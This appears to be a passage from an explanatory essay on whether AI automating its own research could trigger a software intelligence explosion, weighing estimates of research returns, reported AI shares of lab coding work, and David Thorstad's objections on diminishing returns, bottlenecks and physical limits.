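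Chan and colleagues rely on newer estimates of *r* by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central values for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide, and only one of the three excludes values below 1. If *r* stayed at these levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, Chan and colleagues calculate that AI software would be improving ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

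That calculation uses the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, in which doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of research by 2^1.4, or about 2.6. This assumption is generous. Economists usually assume that the pace less than doubles, because people duplicate each other's work. If doubling the researchers exactly doubles the pace and *r* stays the same, the tenfold acceleration takes almost two years. If it multiplies the pace by only 2^0.7, or about 1.6, which is Greenblatt's allowance for duplication, the acceleration takes more than two and a half years.

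The review finds the evidence on compute mixed. It interprets Whitfill and Wu's second result as ruling out a software explosion if useful experiments have to grow with the largest training runs. It also warns that the internet won't supply enough new text to sustain even the current pace after 2028. AI systems can generate their own training data for AI research, where tests are quick, but less easily for biology. The loop could therefore produce systems that are superhuman at improving AI long before they are superhuman at everything else.

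These estimates are about what happens after AI has taken over all AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examine how strong the feedback loop is already. They add up two effects of a 1% improvement in algorithms on the rate of further improvement. The direct effect is usually weak because ideas become harder to find. The second effect comes from better algorithms making AI systems more capable of helping to find further improvements. If the two effects add up to more than 1%, progress accelerates even if the number of people and chips stays fixed. In the fully automated model above, the sum is (2 − 1/*r*)%, which is above 1% exactly when *r* is above 1.

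They measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work. At that rate, a five-point gain raises productivity by 54%, short of the doubling needed.

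So the loop was probably too weak in 2026 to sustain itself, although Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger. In a research note for METR (2026), two of them call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Engineers' reports are also a poor measure of productivity, because a programmer who writes code twice as fast may spend the time she saves on less important work.

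According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of the code the company approved in May 2026, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025. The share of its research and development that AI did with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the second figure. Neither figure measures how much faster research is going. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real speedup could be larger, because AI also helps with the other 74%, or smaller, because people have to check what it produces. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

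Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that an AI able to design and develop its successor on its own does not exist yet and "is not inevitable", but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* is more sceptical. It accepts that models will become central to AI development, but expects more repetition and waste as companies add agents and compute, making progress closer to linear than explosive. Greenblatt allows for the same effect when researchers get in each other's way, but its size among thousands of AI agents is unknown.

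### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad makes the most detailed case against explosive growth. He accepts for the sake of argument that AI could reach roughly human intelligence, but doubts that self-improvement would then quickly make it orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

He argues first that this is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence. Rapid growth often ends without warning. A famous 1960 model, fitted to the accelerating growth of the world's population, predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026. Supporters of an intelligence explosion therefore have to show that rapid growth would continue over many orders of magnitude.

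Thorstad's second objection is that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. The research productivity of the chip industry fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and only huge increases in staff and money kept Moore's law going.

The model with *r* already includes this effect. With *r* = 1.2, the tenth doubling after the first takes about 320 times as much research as the first did, a far steeper decline in research productivity than the chip industry's. Progress still accelerates, because by then the developer has 1,024 times as many researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that across science as a whole, human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, so a field can slow down even if its ideas become only a little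 harder to find. AI labour grows hundreds of times faster. So we can't tell whether diminishing returns will prevent progress from speeding up without estimating how steep they are.

Bottlenecks are a more serious problem. If nine tenths of a process becomes infinitely fast and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. In AI research, the slow tenth might be large experiments, training runs or some kind of judgement that AI lacks. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that growth can still explode if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough, but they have no data on which tasks those are. A tenfold speedup would still fit ten years of research into one, so a bottleneck of this size rules out an explosion but doesn't make takeoff slow.

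Thorstad also argues that physical limits stop all growth, and his main example is the approaching end of Moore's law. A software loop doesn't need smaller transistors, but there must be some limit to what a given chip can do, and *r* has to fall to zero as software approaches it. Eth and Davidson see no reason for that limit to be just above the first human-level systems. They expect developers to train those systems with orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain performs before adulthood, which would leave a lot of room for improvement.

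His last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources used to produce it. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. Transistor counts rose by a factor of 33 million in fifty years, but hardly anyone would say that computers became more intelligent by the same factor.

But whether a gain is linear depends on the scale. On the Elo scale used for chess, every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a measure that grows exponentially, and METR has since published one candidate, its time horizons. But their growth has depended on exponential growth in compute, so they don't show what would happen on a fixed stock of chips. The relevant quantity for the feedback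 loop is how much research the system gets done, which neither Elo ratings nor transistor counts measure.

Thorstad's doubts about sustained growth are stronger than his doubts about growth itself, and some people who take a software explosion seriously partly agree with him. Davidson and Houlden estimate how much progress the loop would bring before it fizzles out. They put the chance of getting more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, in less than one year at about 60%, and the chance of getting more than ten years of progress in that time at only about 20%.
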